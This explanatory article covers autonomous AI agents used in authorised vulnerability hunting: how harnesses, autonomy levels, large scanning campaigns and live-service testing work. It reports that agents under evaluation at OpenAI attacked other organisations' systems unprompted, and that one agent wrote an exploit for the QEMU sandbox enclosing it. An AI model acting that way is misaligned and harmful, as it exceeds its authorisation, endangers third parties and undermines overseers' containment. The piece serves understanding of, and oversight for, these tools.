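# Autonomous AI agents in authorised vulnerability hunting: how they work and what oversight they need

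## Background: software flaws, bug bounties and AI agents

Autonomous vulnerability hunting is the use of AI systems to search software for security flaws, prove that the flaws are real and report them to people who can fix them, often with no person acting between start and finish. These systems are agents, which are language models that plan and use tools over many steps to reach a goal. Software companies run them on their own code, security firms sell them as a testing service, and AI developers use them to search other people's open-source projects. The hunting is authorised when someone entitled to give permission has given it. Most of the argument about these agents starts from the fact that an agent that does this work well also has the skills to break into systems.

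### Flaws, exploits and proofs

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets someone make it do something its owner does not allow. Suppose a web service stores short notes. A user's program sends the service a note and the note's length, and on request the service sends back that many characters. The programmer forgot to check that the stated length matches the note's actual length. A user can therefore send a five-character note, give its length as five thousand, and get back the note plus whatever lay next to it in the server's memory, which might include another user's password.

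The missing comparison is the vulnerability. The message with the false length is an exploit, which is an input or procedure that makes use of a vulnerability. A proof of vulnerability is a repeatable demonstration that the flaw is real. The finder could start a private copy of the service, put a made-up password in its memory, send the message and show that the service returns the password. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of what language models have shown they can do in vulnerability research, counts a working exploit as a proof of vulnerability.

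Owners want proof because code can look broken and still be safe. Suppose a second program sits in front of the note service and discards every message with a wrong length. The comparison is still missing, but nobody can exploit that. HackerOne's *Glossary* calls this a "weakness", a feature of a program that might lead to a vulnerability but isn't necessarily exploitable on its own. Someone who reads only the service's own code could easily mistake the weakness for a vulnerability and report it, and the owner would then waste an afternoon investigating.

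A finder can send the proof message to a private copy of the service without harming anyone. Sending the same message to the live service returns real people's data, and the server's logs look the same whether the sender meant to help or to steal.

### How outsiders report flaws

A bug bounty programme is a standing offer to pay outsiders who report flaws under published rules. A disclosure programme also publishes rules and a channel for reports, but it doesn't pay for them. Netscape offered bounties for flaws in its browser in 1995. Some large companies now run their own programmes, and many other organisations use a platform such as HackerOne, founded in 2012, which hosts the rules, passes on the reports and pays out the rewards that each organisation sets.

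Any programme's rules centre on its scope, which is the set of systems and methods that the owner allows a tester to use. HackerOne has the owner list each asset (a web domain, phone app, source code or device) and mark whether it is open to reports and whether reports on it can earn a bounty. According to HackerOne's *Vulnerability Disclosure Standards*, a report should give a detailed description with steps that the owner can reproduce, or a working demonstration.

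In its *Rules of Engagement*, the code-hosting company GitHub lets testers probe only in-scope sites that they know it operates, and warns that third parties run some of the sites on its subdomains. Testers must use their own accounts when trying to bypass an access control. If they come across other people's personal data, they must report the flaw immediately, look no further and delete any copies. GitHub permits automated tools that generate modest traffic. It allows one scan of one machine, for example, but considers 65,000 requests in two minutes excessive. It pays only the first person to report a flaw.

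Some of these rules are easy to build into software, such as a traffic limit, which takes a few lines of code. But working out who operates a subdomain can take investigation, and if the software misidentifies the operator, it will be testing a company that never agreed to be tested.

Most programmes add a safe harbour, an owner's promise not to take legal action against testers who keep to the rules. Under HackerOne's *Gold Standard Safe Harbor Statement*, the owner promises neither to sue nor to report people who make a good-faith effort to comply, and to make their good faith known if somebody else takes them to court. The owner cannot make that promise for anyone else. If the note service keeps its data on machines that belong to another company, the statement does not bind that company. Nor does adopting a safe harbour widen the scope, as HackerOne tells programme owners. (What permission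 amounts to in law is a harder matter.)

Coordinated disclosure means reporting a flaw privately to the software's owner and allowing time for a fix before publishing. The deadline, usually 90 days, also stops the owner from ignoring the report indefinitely. Lbath and colleagues point out that this arrangement rests on the assumption that nobody else is likely to find the same flaw in the meantime. They cite an estimate that other people rediscover only about 5.7% of privately held zero-days (flaws the owner does not yet know about) in a year.

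Two large finders stopped relying on that presumption in November 2026. Project Zero, a Google team that hunts for flaws in Google's and other companies' products, now finds several vulnerabilities a week in targets where it once found a few a year, according to Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*. It still allows 90 days, but will allow 60 from 2 February 2027 and 30 from 3 January 2028. Three days after that announcement, Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cut the AI developer's window from 90 days to 30 for flaws of high or critical severity and to 45 for the rest, for reports made from 1 January 2027. Both organisations argue that AI has made it more likely that several parties will find the same flaw. That is plausible, but neither announcement gives a rediscovery rate to compare with the old 5.7%.

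Silvanovich argues that severity should not guide timing, because it does not affect how likely attackers are to find a flaw. But Anthropic gives owners longer for less severe flaws. Anthropic also waits 30 days after a fix before publishing the technical details, so that users have time to install it. Project Zero has dropped its own version of that wait, arguing that attackers can now work out the flaw from the fix almost at once. In the note service, for example, anyone who compares the old version with the new one finds an added length check and knows what to send to a server that still runs the old one.

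All these deadlines come from finders who set their own terms. A tester who reports through a bounty programme often gives up that choice. HackerOne lets an owner forbid publication or require testers to get consent first. If the owner requires consent but leaves a tester's requests unanswered for 180 days, the tester may publish unless the programme's policy forbids it.

### Agents, harnesses and older tools

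Security testers have used automation for decades. A scanner checks a system against a list of known patterns. A fuzzer feeds a program random inputs and checks whether it crashes. Neither would do well on the note service. The scanner has no entry for a flaw that nobody has described yet. The fuzzer might well hit on a false length, but the service would send back too much data without crashing, so a fuzzer that checks only for crashes would record nothing. Even when such tools succeed, much of what they flag is harmless, and until recently, Lbath and colleagues write, human experts had to sort the candidates, prove the real ones and repair them.

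An agent can read the service's code, notice that nothing compares the number with the note, write a message to test the idea, send it to a copy of the service, read the response and try again. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) makes the same distinction between scanners, which execute predefined patterns, and agents, which reason about their approach and change it as they go.

Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* explains that a language model on its own responds to one prompt and stops. It keeps no memory between calls, and it can request the use of a tool but cannot run one. The harness is the ordinary software around the model that gives it tools, memory, tasks and limits. The harness sends the model a goal and a list of tools, and the model returns a request, such as to open a file. The harness opens the file and sends back the contents, and the exchange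 repeats until the work is finished or a limit stops it. Cloudflare, which sells infrastructure for agents, includes approval steps among the things a harness usually handles.

Every action an agent takes passes through a program, called a harness, that can refuse the action or hold it until a person agrees. An agent has a human in the loop when a person must approve its actions or reports before they take effect. How much control the harness provides depends on the tools it gives the model. A full command line with an open internet connection removes much of that control, because the model can then write its own program to send requests.

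*The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (Happe, Cito and Wachter, 2026) argues that agents differ from conventional tools because they loosen three limits at once. With a conventional tool, one can list the possible actions in advance, the configuration limits the effects, and the skill required limits how many people can use it. Older tools sometimes broke one of these limits. Nobody can predict what a fuzzer will find, for instance, but its output is a list of findings that does nothing by itself. An agent may choose an action on the spot and take it on someone else's machine, for an operator (the person or organisation that sets the agent running and answers for it) who could not have done it by hand. The argument is conceptual and is not backed by measurements of harm, but it explains why rules written for scanners fit agents badly.

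### The autonomy scale

The word "autonomous" covers a wide range of systems, and vendors use it freely. Lbath and colleagues offer a scale, modelled on the levels of driving automation, that defines each level by the work left to the human.

| Level | What the system does | What the human still does |
|---|---|---|
| A0 | Nothing | The whole task |
| A1 | Advises | Performs every action |
| A2 | Carries out specific steps | Specifies those steps |
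| A3 | Plans and runs the task | Prepares each target, or helps when the agent gets stuck |
| A4 | Completes the task on a given target unaided | Chooses the target |
| A5 | Chooses its own targets, works across many of them over long periods and recovers from its own failures | Nothing within the task |

An agent's level of autonomy is rated separately for four tasks: finding a flaw, proving it, fixing it and checking the fix. A level counts only if most of the results are correct, so an agent that works alone but is usually wrong gets no credit for autonomy. Correctness is measured by precision, the share of an agent's delivered reports that describe real flaws. Precision doesn't account for the flaws an agent missed, which nobody can count in real software.

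The step from A4 to A5 matters most for oversight. At A4 a person names the target, and so has at least had the chance to read the programme's rules and decide whether permission exists. At A5 the agent chooses the target, and unless the harness contains a check, it can send its first request before anyone has asked whose system it is. The scale does not separate permitted choices from forbidden ones. An agent that chose freely among the programmes on a bounty platform and kept to each one's rules would be at A5, and so would one that attacked strangers. The evidence that Lbath and colleagues give for A5 is of unauthorised attacks. In July 2026, agents under evaluation at OpenAI turned to other organisations' systems without human direction and exploited unknown flaws in them.

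Having a human check the results afterwards does not lower an agent's autonomy level. Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, almost always without human intervention. Yet under Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, a human researcher has generally reviewed and confirmed each report before it reaches the maintainer, the person who looks after an open-source project and receives its security reports. This review is compatible with level A4, which describes how the agent worked and not who reads the report before it is sent. The levels also describe what a system has shown it can do, so an operator can still run a capable agent with an approval at every step. Review afterwards can catch a mistaken report, but it comes too late to stop a request that has already reached a live server.

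### From contest machines to unattended agents

Systems that find software flaws without human help are older than language models. In 2016 DARPA, the US defence department's research agency, held the Cyber Grand Challenge, in which competing systems found, proved and patched flaws in software written for the contest, with no human control. Language models entered the field after ChatGPT was released in November 2022. Happe and colleagues report that the prototypes of 2023 were mostly interactive, with a specialist questioning the model, often while gathering public information about a target, and that connecting the model to real tools was tedious. That connection became much easier during 2024. Models still mostly performed single steps in human-designed pipelines, such as writing the small programs a fuzzer needs, but according to Lbath and colleagues, the first agents that planned the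 whole task and found unknown flaws in real software also appeared that year. Some of those flaws received CVE records, which are entries in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. Unattended agents followed from mid-2025, and by April 2026 they could run on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download.

An operator can now start an agent in the evening and by morning have a list of proven flaws in other people's software, without making any decisions in between. This raises the question of what oversight such agents need. A person could approve each action, or only each report. The harness could enforce the scope, or the model's developer could decide who gets to use it at all. Each of these controls slows the work or leaves some flaws unfound, and people who work in the field disagree about which are worthwhile.

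## How an agent finds and proves a flaw in source code

An agent that hunts for flaws in open-source software usually works on a repository, the published folder that holds a project's source code and change history. The operator downloads a copy and gives the agent tools to read, build and run the code. The agent tests the code on the operator's own machines, so if all goes well, it doesn't touch anyone else's system before there is a flaw to report.

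Most systems follow similar steps. They choose the code to search and map it, identify a possible flaw and try to disprove it, then run the program to check whether the flaw is real. After that they remove duplicates, rate severity and draft a fix. *From AI Agents to RCE* (Lair, 2026) describes how the security firm Quarkslab applied a version of this process to FreeRDP, an open-source program for viewing and controlling another computer over a network. Agents did the preliminary work, and a researcher checked every important step.

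### Choosing and mapping the code

People chose the target at Quarkslab, whereas OpenAI's Aardvark (now Codex Security) examines the customer's own repository. Aardvark works out from the repository who might attack the software and how, then checks each new change against this threat model. According to Lair, this approach is sensible for one's own code but doesn't help with a program the auditor has never touched.

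Even a single project may have too much code to read with equal care. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* (November 2026) describes a search of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, in which "scout agents" made the first pass. They narrowed the search to 2.8 million lines, or 7% of the code, according to a Russian news report, OpenNET's *948 уязвимостей в ядре Linux с подтверждёнными эксплоитами для получения прав root* (2026). DeepSec, an open-source scanner from Vercel Labs, makes the first pass without a model. Its harness matches text patterns and hands the matching files to an agent. Both methods save a great deal of money, but they miss flaws in the files they skip, and someone reading the results can't tell that those flaws were missed.

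The agent must then trace how the chosen parts connect, because a check missing from one function may be in the function that calls it. Ordinary analysis software can build a call graph, which records which functions call which, and the harness lets the model query it. The model also reads the documentation and configuration and identifies where outside data enters the program. Quarkslab's first stage combines a call graph with slicing, which extracts only the code relevant to one value or path. Call graphs have gaps because some programs choose which function to call only while they are running.

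A model can take in only so much text at once, so early findings drop out of view during a long search. APNIC (2026), the internet address registry for the Asia-Pacific region, published an account of a harness that gets round this by keeping a journal on disk. Each agent starts with an empty context and reads the journal to pick up the work. One investigation of a medium-sized codebase used about 10 million tokens, the word fragments developers use to bill for their models, and cost $150 with Anthropic's Opus or $30 with its cheaper Sonnet. The open-weight GLM 5.1 needed 27 million tokens on average to reach the same conclusion, at a cost close to Sonnet's.

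### Forming a suspicion and attacking it

Lair writes that a security researcher's real work is the moment of suspicion, such as noticing that a program checks a length in one place but not in another. That moment takes seconds, but a person may read code for days to reach it. Quarkslab's harness is designed to shorten the reading. Conventional software analyses the code, a set of "lenses" selects different information from the results, and the agents propose ways an attacker might reach the program.

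A suspicion is easier to check if the agent has to write it down in a fixed form. *Co-RedTeam* (He, Fox and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built at Google that splits the work into a discovery stage and an exploitation stage. In the discovery stage, an analysis agent must give an evidence chain for each suspected flaw, with the file and line. The chain names the place where outside data comes in, the place where it could do damage, and the conditions that let it get from one to the other. For the note service described earlier, the chain would start at the length that the user states and end at the line that copies that many characters into the reply, and the condition would be that nothing in between checks the stated length against the note's actual length. The harness supplies the tools for reading code and reference material on known kinds of flaw.

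Models often produce chains whose steps are correct but don't establish a security flaw. The agent may not have seen the second program that discards bad messages before they reach the note service, or it may have found an ordinary bug. Galea Curmi and Wilde (2026), in *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?*, count a defect as a security flaw only if an attacker can reach it and it has a security consequence. A crash that a stranger's message can trigger qualifies, but one that only a badly written internal settings file can trigger does not.

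In Co-RedTeam, a critique agent then looks for reasons to doubt each suspected flaw. It can read the code and the reference material itself, and it approves the suspected flaw, rejects it or returns it with comments. The analysis agent looks for better evidence or drops the suspected flaw, and the two agents continue until the list stops changing. DeepSec uses a simpler method, in which the same model rechecks each of its reports in a new session with a slightly different prompt.

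These reviews discard real flaws along with false ones. Galea Curmi and Wilde ran DeepSec with 24 combinations of model and runner (the software that drives the model). The models explicitly rejected 1,232 of their own reports, of which a later review judged 541 false and 680 true. The actual loss was smaller because a model had often kept another report of the same flaw. With duplicates removed, the self-checks had discarded 455 real findings, including ordinary bugs, and kept 3,979. An operator who uses this filter loses about a tenth of the real findings in exchange for a shorter list.

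Quarkslab's researcher reviewed leads only after the machine had filtered them. Lair's reasoning is that a researcher's attention is scarcer than findings, so the harness should search widely and use computing time to filter the results before a person looks at them. The researcher then confirmed or dismissed the remaining leads, directed the investigation and decided which leads deserved more time.

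### Running the program

Even after careful reading, a suspected flaw is only a prediction about what the program will do. To test it, the harness starts a container or a virtual machine, which isolates part of the computer, and copies the project into it. The model writes commands to build and start the program, reads any error messages and corrects the commands. Much of the effort goes into routine problems such as a missing library or a wrong file path.

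Agents easily get stuck here, repeating a command that has already failed. Co-RedTeam's second stage deals with this by keeping a written plan in which each step has a goal, an action and a status, such as done or blocked. A planner agent proposes the next command, and another agent checks that it is well formed and fits the goal. An execution agent runs the command in the container, and an evaluation agent turns the raw output into advice for the planner, which revises the later steps as well as the failed one. The harness gives a command line only to the agents that execute things, and gives tools for reading to those that look for flaws.

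He et al. report that Co-RedTeam succeeded in over 60% of exploitation tasks on standard benchmarks but reached only about 20% accuracy in detecting flaws. In the exploitation tasks, the system can start from a description of the flaw, which removes the hardest part of the search. Newer models have surely changed both figures since February 2026. The gap is still a reason to check whether the agent behind any reported success rate had to find the flaw or was told where it was.

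Isolation can fail too. During OpenAI's Linux work, an agent's attempts to exploit a kernel flaw kept ending in a crash. The agent traced the crash to a bug in QEMU, the software that simulated the test machine, and added that bug to its report. At the next stage, where agents turned reported flaws into working exploits, an agent also wrote one for QEMU, OpenNET reports. Such an exploit could provide a way out of the simulated machine. No one had to tell an agent to attack its own enclosure, because the QEMU bug was already on the list of flaws to exploit. Operators of such a pipeline would do well to put a second barrier around the first and keep the enclosure's own software off the list of targets.

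When an attempt works, the agent saves the input and the steps as a proof of vulnerability. The proof has to show that an outside user could exploit the flaw. Suppose an agent tests the note service with a small program that calls the copying function directly. It gets back too much data, but it has bypassed the second program, which would have discarded the message. The harness can prevent this mistake by requiring the agent to send its input by the same route as an outside user's message, to a normally configured copy of the service. OpenAI tested its kernel exploits on common versions of Linux with the usual protections switched on.

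Proofs also differ in how much they show. A crash that anyone can reproduce is normally enough for a maintainer to start on a fix. A full exploit shows how much damage the flaw allows, but an attacker could also use it unchanged. In Quarkslab's work, the third stage sorted the leads and wrote proofs for the promising ones, the fourth looked for flaws that could be chained, so that one makes another usable, and the fifth built a full exploit. The work on FreeRDP found two flaws that together let an attacker run code on a FreeRDP user's machine.

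Lair never meant the system to run unattended, and argues that a tool which decides everything alone returns only a conclusion, so someone must redo the work to check it. A repeatable proof partly answers this objection, because the owner can run it without repeating the search. But it doesn't show whether the agent searched in sensible places, which the researcher's steering is meant to ensure. One audit can't show how much that steering helped.

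GitHub's security team gives its agent more of the guidance in advance. Stubbings (2026), in *How we found 24 Android vulnerabilities*, credits the results to "targeted AI taskflows", which are prepared sequences of tasks for an agent. GitHub has released the agent as open source, and app developers can run it on their own code. Outsiders can repeat this method more easily than Quarkslab's, but an agent following a prepared sequence may be less likely to pursue an oddity that the sequence's writer did not foresee.

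### Duplicates, severity and a draft fix

If a single missing check can be reached along five paths, an agent that tries all five writes five reports of one flaw. Different models also describe the same flaw in different words. To handle these duplicates, Galea Curmi and Wilde use ordinary software to retrieve earlier findings that might match, then have a model decide whether they share a root cause with the new one. A separate flaw may never get fixed if the model wrongly merges it into another report, and the maintainer has to sort out any duplicates the model misses.

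The model also rates the severity of each flaw, and its ratings tend to be too high. Maintainers told Galea Curmi and Wilde that the ratings in their study tended to be too high. An agent that sees only the repository can't see the other defences around the running system, and the owner may already have accepted a particular risk. A harness can require evidence that an outsider can reach the flaw, but it can't check for a firewall that the repository doesn't mention.

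Finally, the model drafts a fix. The harness applies it to the copy, reruns the proof to check that it now fails, and runs the project's own tests to check that nothing else has broken. Lbath and colleagues consider both checks necessary but not sufficient, because the fix must also remove the cause. In the note service, for example, a model's fix could reject any requested length above one thousand. The proof, which asks for five thousand characters, would then fail and every test would pass, but a user could still send a five-character note and ask for nine hundred characters. A second model can look for such partial fixes. On a benchmark of real repairs, one such model agreed with a careful human reader in 85% of cases, so a person would still need to catch the other 15%.

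### Three large campaigns

Google's Big Sleep gave a language model the tools a human researcher uses: a code browser, a debugger and a way to run programs. In 2024 it found a memory flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program, that extensive fuzzing had missed. It later found another SQLite flaw that attackers already knew about, and twenty more in projects such as FFmpeg and ImageMagick, according to Lair. By October 2026 Google had reported 87 of its findings to maintainers, who had fixed nearly all of them. That is a small number for two years' work by current standards, because the programme is selective.

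DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, whose final took place in August 2025, tested systems that had to run without human help. The organisers planted flaws in real open-source projects. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) reports that the finalists found 54 of the 63 planted flaws, at an average cost of about $152 per competition task. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted, and fixed 11 of them. The contest is unusual because the organisers could count the planted flaws that the systems missed. However, planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones. Lair also points out that these systems relied on ready-made programs for feeding test inputs to the code. No such programs existed for the part of FreeRDP that interested Quarkslab.

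OpenAI searched the Linux kernel on a larger scale. After the scouts had chosen the code, analyst agents looked for flaws in it. Other agents tested the candidates in virtual machines, developed the successful tests into full exploits and drafted patches. A person then checked every exploit and patch. The pipeline identified 1,724 flaws. For 948 of them, it produced an exploit that gives someone with an ordinary account full control of the machine, and for 291, an exploit that leaks information. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Cyber Model Found Ways to Attack Nearly 1,000 Linux Flaws* (2026) names the model as GPT-6 Cyber, while OpenNET names the earlier GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Cyber. OpenAI may have used several models, since its account discusses stronger models finding more vulnerabilities.

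*AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the 948 exploits came from one scan. Using the models cost about $1.21 million, which is roughly $1,279 for each exploited flaw, or about $700 per flaw across all 1,724. Neither figure includes the wages of the people who checked the results. OpenNET compares the cost with the $20,000 to $70,000 that hacking contests pay for a similar exploit, though a prize also has to compensate a researcher for failed attempts and for giving up the chance to sell the exploit elsewhere.

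Most of the 948 exploits would not work everywhere. OpenAI also tried them on the locked-down version of Linux that Google uses for its kernelCTF contest, where far less of the kernel is open to attack, and 21 of the exploits for taking control succeeded. By comparison, human and other contestants had managed only 26 there in all of 2026. The scan also found hundreds of flaws that matter mainly on ordinary machines.

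Ranking these systems by price would be a mistake, because a task in the AI Cyber Challenge, a working kernel exploit and a confirmed finding in a small web project are different products. In the study by Galea Curmi and Wilde, confirmed security flaws cost between one cent and $2.90 each in model fees, but confirmation did not require an exploit that defeats an operating system's protections.

### How much comes from the model and how much from the harness

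Lair maintains that the advantage lies in the system around the model rather than the model itself. Some early finds suggest otherwise. In *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899* (2025), Heelan described finding an unknown flaw in the Linux kernel by sending code to OpenAI's o3 model, without tools or a harness. *Claude Code Found a Linux Vulnerability Hidden for 23 Years* reports that Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, found several remotely exploitable kernel flaws with the company's general coding agent. Heelan had chosen the code himself, so he did some of a harness's work. Carlini automated that step with a short script that went through the kernel's source files and prompted the agent to look for a vulnerability in each.

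The choice of model can greatly affect how often an agent succeeds at writing exploits. Anthropic had two of its models try to turn known flaws in the Firefox browser's JavaScript engine into working exploits. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times.

Galea Curmi and Wilde measured how much the harness contributes to finding flaws. They ran DeepSec on a production codebase of about 150 candidate files, which they call Conduit. Its flaws were not public at the time, which reduces the risk that a model reports a flaw only because its training data described it. They tested four models and varied what the agent received. The minimal prompt only asked it to look for vulnerabilities in a file. The engineered prompt added a role, a table of vulnerability types and advice on avoiding false alarms. A third version added a call graph,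 with notes on where outside data enters and where it could do harm. The table gives the average number of confirmed security flaws per run, with the share of false or unresolved reports in brackets.

| Model | Minimal prompt | Engineered prompt | Engineered prompt and call graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80.0 (10.0%) | 86.5 (6.5%) | 80.0 (5.3%) |
| Composer-2.5 | 72.5 (18.4%) | 91.5 (11.2%) | 87.0 (18.3%) |
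| GLM-5.1 | 30.5 (13.3%) | 71.5 (28.4%) | 42.0 (29.4%) |
| Gemma-4-31B | 13.0 (32.3%) | 21.0 (20.8%) | 25.5 (32.9%) |

Galea Curmi and Wilde stress the difference between the first and last columns. The weaker the model, the more it gained in percentage terms, and GPT-5.5, the strongest of the four by their ranking, gained nothing. They infer that a strong model can already work out the connections that the graph supplies. But most of the benefit came from the written instructions, since the middle column shows that three of the four models did better with the engineered prompt alone than with the graph added. Only Gemma, the smallest, found more with the graph.

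GLM-5.1 found more than twice as many flaws with the engineered prompt, but a run cost $71 instead of $13, and the share of its reports that were false also doubled. There were only two runs of each version, and a model's count could shift by a third from one run to the next, so small differences in the table mean little. In a separate test on 21 C and C++ files with known flaws, each model found one or two more flaws with the call graph. Models also gained on Conduit, but the improvement in this test could easily be chance.

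The choice of model made a larger difference than any change to the harness. With the same engineered prompt, the 24 configurations averaged between 11.5 and 121 security flaws per run, about a tenfold range. Changing the prompt and context moved GPT-5.5's result only between 77.5 and 91, and GLM-5.1's between 30.5 and 71.5. The comparison is rough because some models also ran under different runners. It is also weak evidence about harnesses that let the agent build and run the program during the search, since DeepSec's discovery stage works mainly by reading.

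GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, was the best at finding flaws. Price was a poor predictor of performance. GPT-5.6 Luna found more security flaws per run than GPT-5.5, at 11 cents each compared with $1.25, though a somewhat higher share of its reports were false.

No model came close to finding all 265 distinct security flaws that the runs found together. GLM-5.3 found 160 in its two runs, and 38 of the flaws were each found by only one model. A single run typically found between 68% and 91% of what the same model found in two. Someone who wants good coverage should therefore run several models several times, which is affordable at these prices, but a person then has to read a longer and more repetitive list.

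### When agents first worked unaided

The table gives Lbath and colleagues' dates for when an agent first completed each task on real software without human intervention (level A4 on their scale). It lists separate dates for getting most results correct and for matching an expert's reliability.

| Task | Most results correct | As reliable as an expert | Most results correct, on an open-weight model |
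|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a flaw | June 2025 | August 2025 | April 2026 |
| Proving it | June 2025 | August 2025 | April 2026 |
| Fixing it | October 2025 | September 2026 | August 2026 (inferred) |
| Checking the fix | October 2025 | September 2026 | Only on a benchmark, October 2026 |

The June 2025 date rests on results from XBOW, a security company whose agent tests running services. Programmes on HackerOne had judged 72% of its 886 closed reports genuine. Excluding results that a system's builder reported without checkable details moves the date for finding and proving to August 2025, when an agent for Android apps had 97% of its reported flaws confirmed. A source-code agent called RepoAudit had reached 94% in May 2025, but a person still had to prepare its targets or help when it got stuck. By May 2026, Claude Mythos Preview was finding flaws with an expert's precision in code that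 people and fuzzers had examined for years, and outside firms had confirmed about nine in ten of the findings they assessed.

The dates for fixes are less certain. By October 2025 Google's CodeMender had contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects, which is good evidence that agents could write acceptable fixes. The evidence for expert reliability comes mainly from OpenAI's Defense Factory, a service for selected partners where only 0.53% of fixes had to be withdrawn. But owners withdraw a fix when it causes trouble, and a fix that leaves part of the flaw in place may not cause any. Most of the evidence on checking fixes comes from the developers' own reports, and under the stricter standard the first date moves from October 2025 to September 2026.

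Every date in the table is when a result was published, so the ability may be older. The ratings also involve judgement. Lbath and colleagues had AI agents gather and score the evidence, but when two of the researchers rated 16 entries by hand, they agreed with the agents on only 10. After the researchers wrote clearer rules and the agents rescored everything, agreement on the level of individual results rose to 90%. A difference of a month is within this method's margin of error. The order is more reliable, and it shows that agents could find and prove flaws on their own some months before they could fix them.

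## How an agent tests a running service and files a report

A live website or programming interface belongs to someone else and has people using it, so an agent can't freely crash and restart it as it can its own copy of a program when hunting in source code. The agent usually can't read the service's code either, so it sends requests and infers from the responses what the program does. Testers call this black-box testing.

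### What changes on a live service

Suppose the note service is now a public website where people sign in and keep private notes, and its owner has invited testers. Without the code, the agent can't see that the length check is missing, only that the service accepts a length that doesn't match the note. But it is also less likely to mistake a harmless weakness for a vulnerability, because if another program discards bad messages before they reach the service, the agent sees them fail.

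Much of what is worth testing is behind a login, so the agent needs accounts. It has to keep each account's session (the temporary credential a site issues after sign-in) active and remember which account sent which request. This can use up most of a token budget. PentesterLab (2026), a training site for web security, summarises the experience of Joseph Thacker and JD, who spent five months building a bug bounty agent. At one point they were using 80% of their tokens trying to log in through automated browsers. They eventually set aside a physical computer with an ordinary Chrome profile, which stayed signed in and passed fresh sessions to the agents in the cloud. The agents started to reach the access control flaws that accounted for much of the real impact only after this change.

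Some actions on a live site can't be undone. An agent that explores by pressing every button may delete a note, place an order or email a stranger, and restoring a backup won't unsend the email. Even failed attempts can do harm, since repeated wrong passwords can lock a real user out. By convention, some types of web request only read data and others change it, so a harness can hold back the second type until a person approves. But some sites ignore the convention. If opening a link deletes a note, the filter will let the deletion through because it was sent as a read request.

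### Reading the rules and choosing where to look

The operator or the agent first extracts the systems in scope, the forbidden methods and the traffic limits from the programme's policy. Owners write these policies for people to read. *The Road to Top 1*, the security company XBOW's account of its 2025 HackerOne campaign, describes using language models and some manual curation to turn policies into data. The company reports "a few hiccups" with this method. One programme removed XBOW because its rules didn't allow automatic scanners. Software that enforces scope could have helped only if the rule had first been extracted from the policy.

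The next step is to list the systems. XBOW put the permitted domains in a database and expanded them into subdomains, with "a bit of 'magic'" that the company doesn't explain. This is risky because third parties run some subdomains. An agent that expands the list automatically needs a way to check who operates each machine before it sends anything more than a routine request.

HackerOne hosts hundreds of thousands of potential targets, so XBOW ranked them. It scored each site on its appearance, technologies and login forms, the number of addresses that responded, and whether a protective filter stood in front. Large programmes often have near-identical copies of a site for development and testing, and a flaw in one is likely to be in the others. XBOW grouped these copies by comparing the sites' text and screenshots, then concentrated on distinct sites.

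The agent signs in to a chosen site, opens pages and records each address, each form and what each account can see. This record serves some of the same purposes as a call graph of source code, but it covers only the pages the agent has found.

### Testing an idea with the smallest step

On the note service, the agent notices that the browser sends a note and its length separately, and hypothesises that the service uses the length without checking it. The agent could test this by stating a length of five thousand, but on the live site that could return other users' data.

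A gentler test is to send a five-character note with a stated length of three. If the service returns only three characters, it is relying on the stated length, and the agent has seen nothing but its own note. The service might still reject lengths that are too long, so the agent next sends the same note with a stated length of six. A rejection disproves the hypothesis. If six characters come back, the service has read one character past the end of the note, and the agent should stop there. The extra character could be someone else's data, and it is little evidence of how much an attacker could get, which the owner can test on a private copy.

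An agent testing a live service should stop once it has proved one flaw, because that is enough for a report. Quarkslab's team went on to combine flaws and build a full exploit, but it was working on its own machines. Few owners of a live service will have agreed to further intrusion, such as looking around inside or taking a password found there and trying it on another system. An agent told to find the most serious flaw it can is likely to carry on, so the harness or the instructions have to define the end point. After stopping, the agent deletes its test notes and any files it left behind.

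### Proving access without reading anyone's data

Suppose each note on the site has an address that ends in a number, and the agent suspects that the site doesn't check who is requesting a note. The agent could change the number at random and see whether a note appears. If one did, the agent would have proved the flaw by opening a stranger's private note.

With two test accounts, the agent can prove the same thing harmlessly. Account B holds a private note containing a long random string, the planted marker. The agent signs in as account A and requests B's note by its address. If the response contains the marker, account A has access to a note that only account B should be able to read, and all the exposed data belongs to the tester.

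This test can produce a false positive in three ways. B's note may be set to be visible to everyone. An agent that handles both sessions may send B's by mistake, so that the site correctly shows B its own note. If A's request contains the marker, the site may repeat it in an error message, as many sites do with a visitor's input. A careful agent therefore checks the sharing setting, keeps the marker out of A's request, and repeats the request from a fresh browser that holds only A's session.

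It helps if the harness generates the marker and plants it without showing it to the model, because a model that has seen the marker could include it in invented evidence. If the marker is twenty random digits, the chance of a correct guess is one in 10²⁰.

Other flaws need different markers:

- To prove that A can delete B's notes, the agent deletes one that the tester wrote for the purpose.
- If a flaw exposes files on the server, the owner can place a file with a random string there and ask testers to return the string.
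- If a flaw makes the server contact other machines, the agent can give it an address on the tester's own machine and look for the visit in the log.

All of these work only if the tester or the owner controls where the marker goes. Nobody outside the company controls what lies next to a note in the server's memory, so the tester still needs the one-character test or a private copy to check for the length flaw.

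### Checking the result independently

A model often accepts weak evidence for its own idea. The first version of Thacker and JD's agent filled a dashboard with reported vulnerabilities, most of which turned out to be false under basic scrutiny. According to PentesterLab, about 80% of the raw findings were false even after Thacker and JD added full logs and loops that made the agent keep investigating. They then added a second agent whose only job was to disprove the first one's findings, which reduced the false share to about 60%.

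Where possible, developers use ordinary software to decide whether a reported flaw is real. XBOW built programs for this, which it calls validators. One checks for cross-site scripting (XSS), a flaw that lets an attacker's code run in a visitor's browser as if it were part of the site. The validator opens the page in an automated browser and checks whether the test script ran, so the result doesn't depend on how persuasive the model's explanation was.

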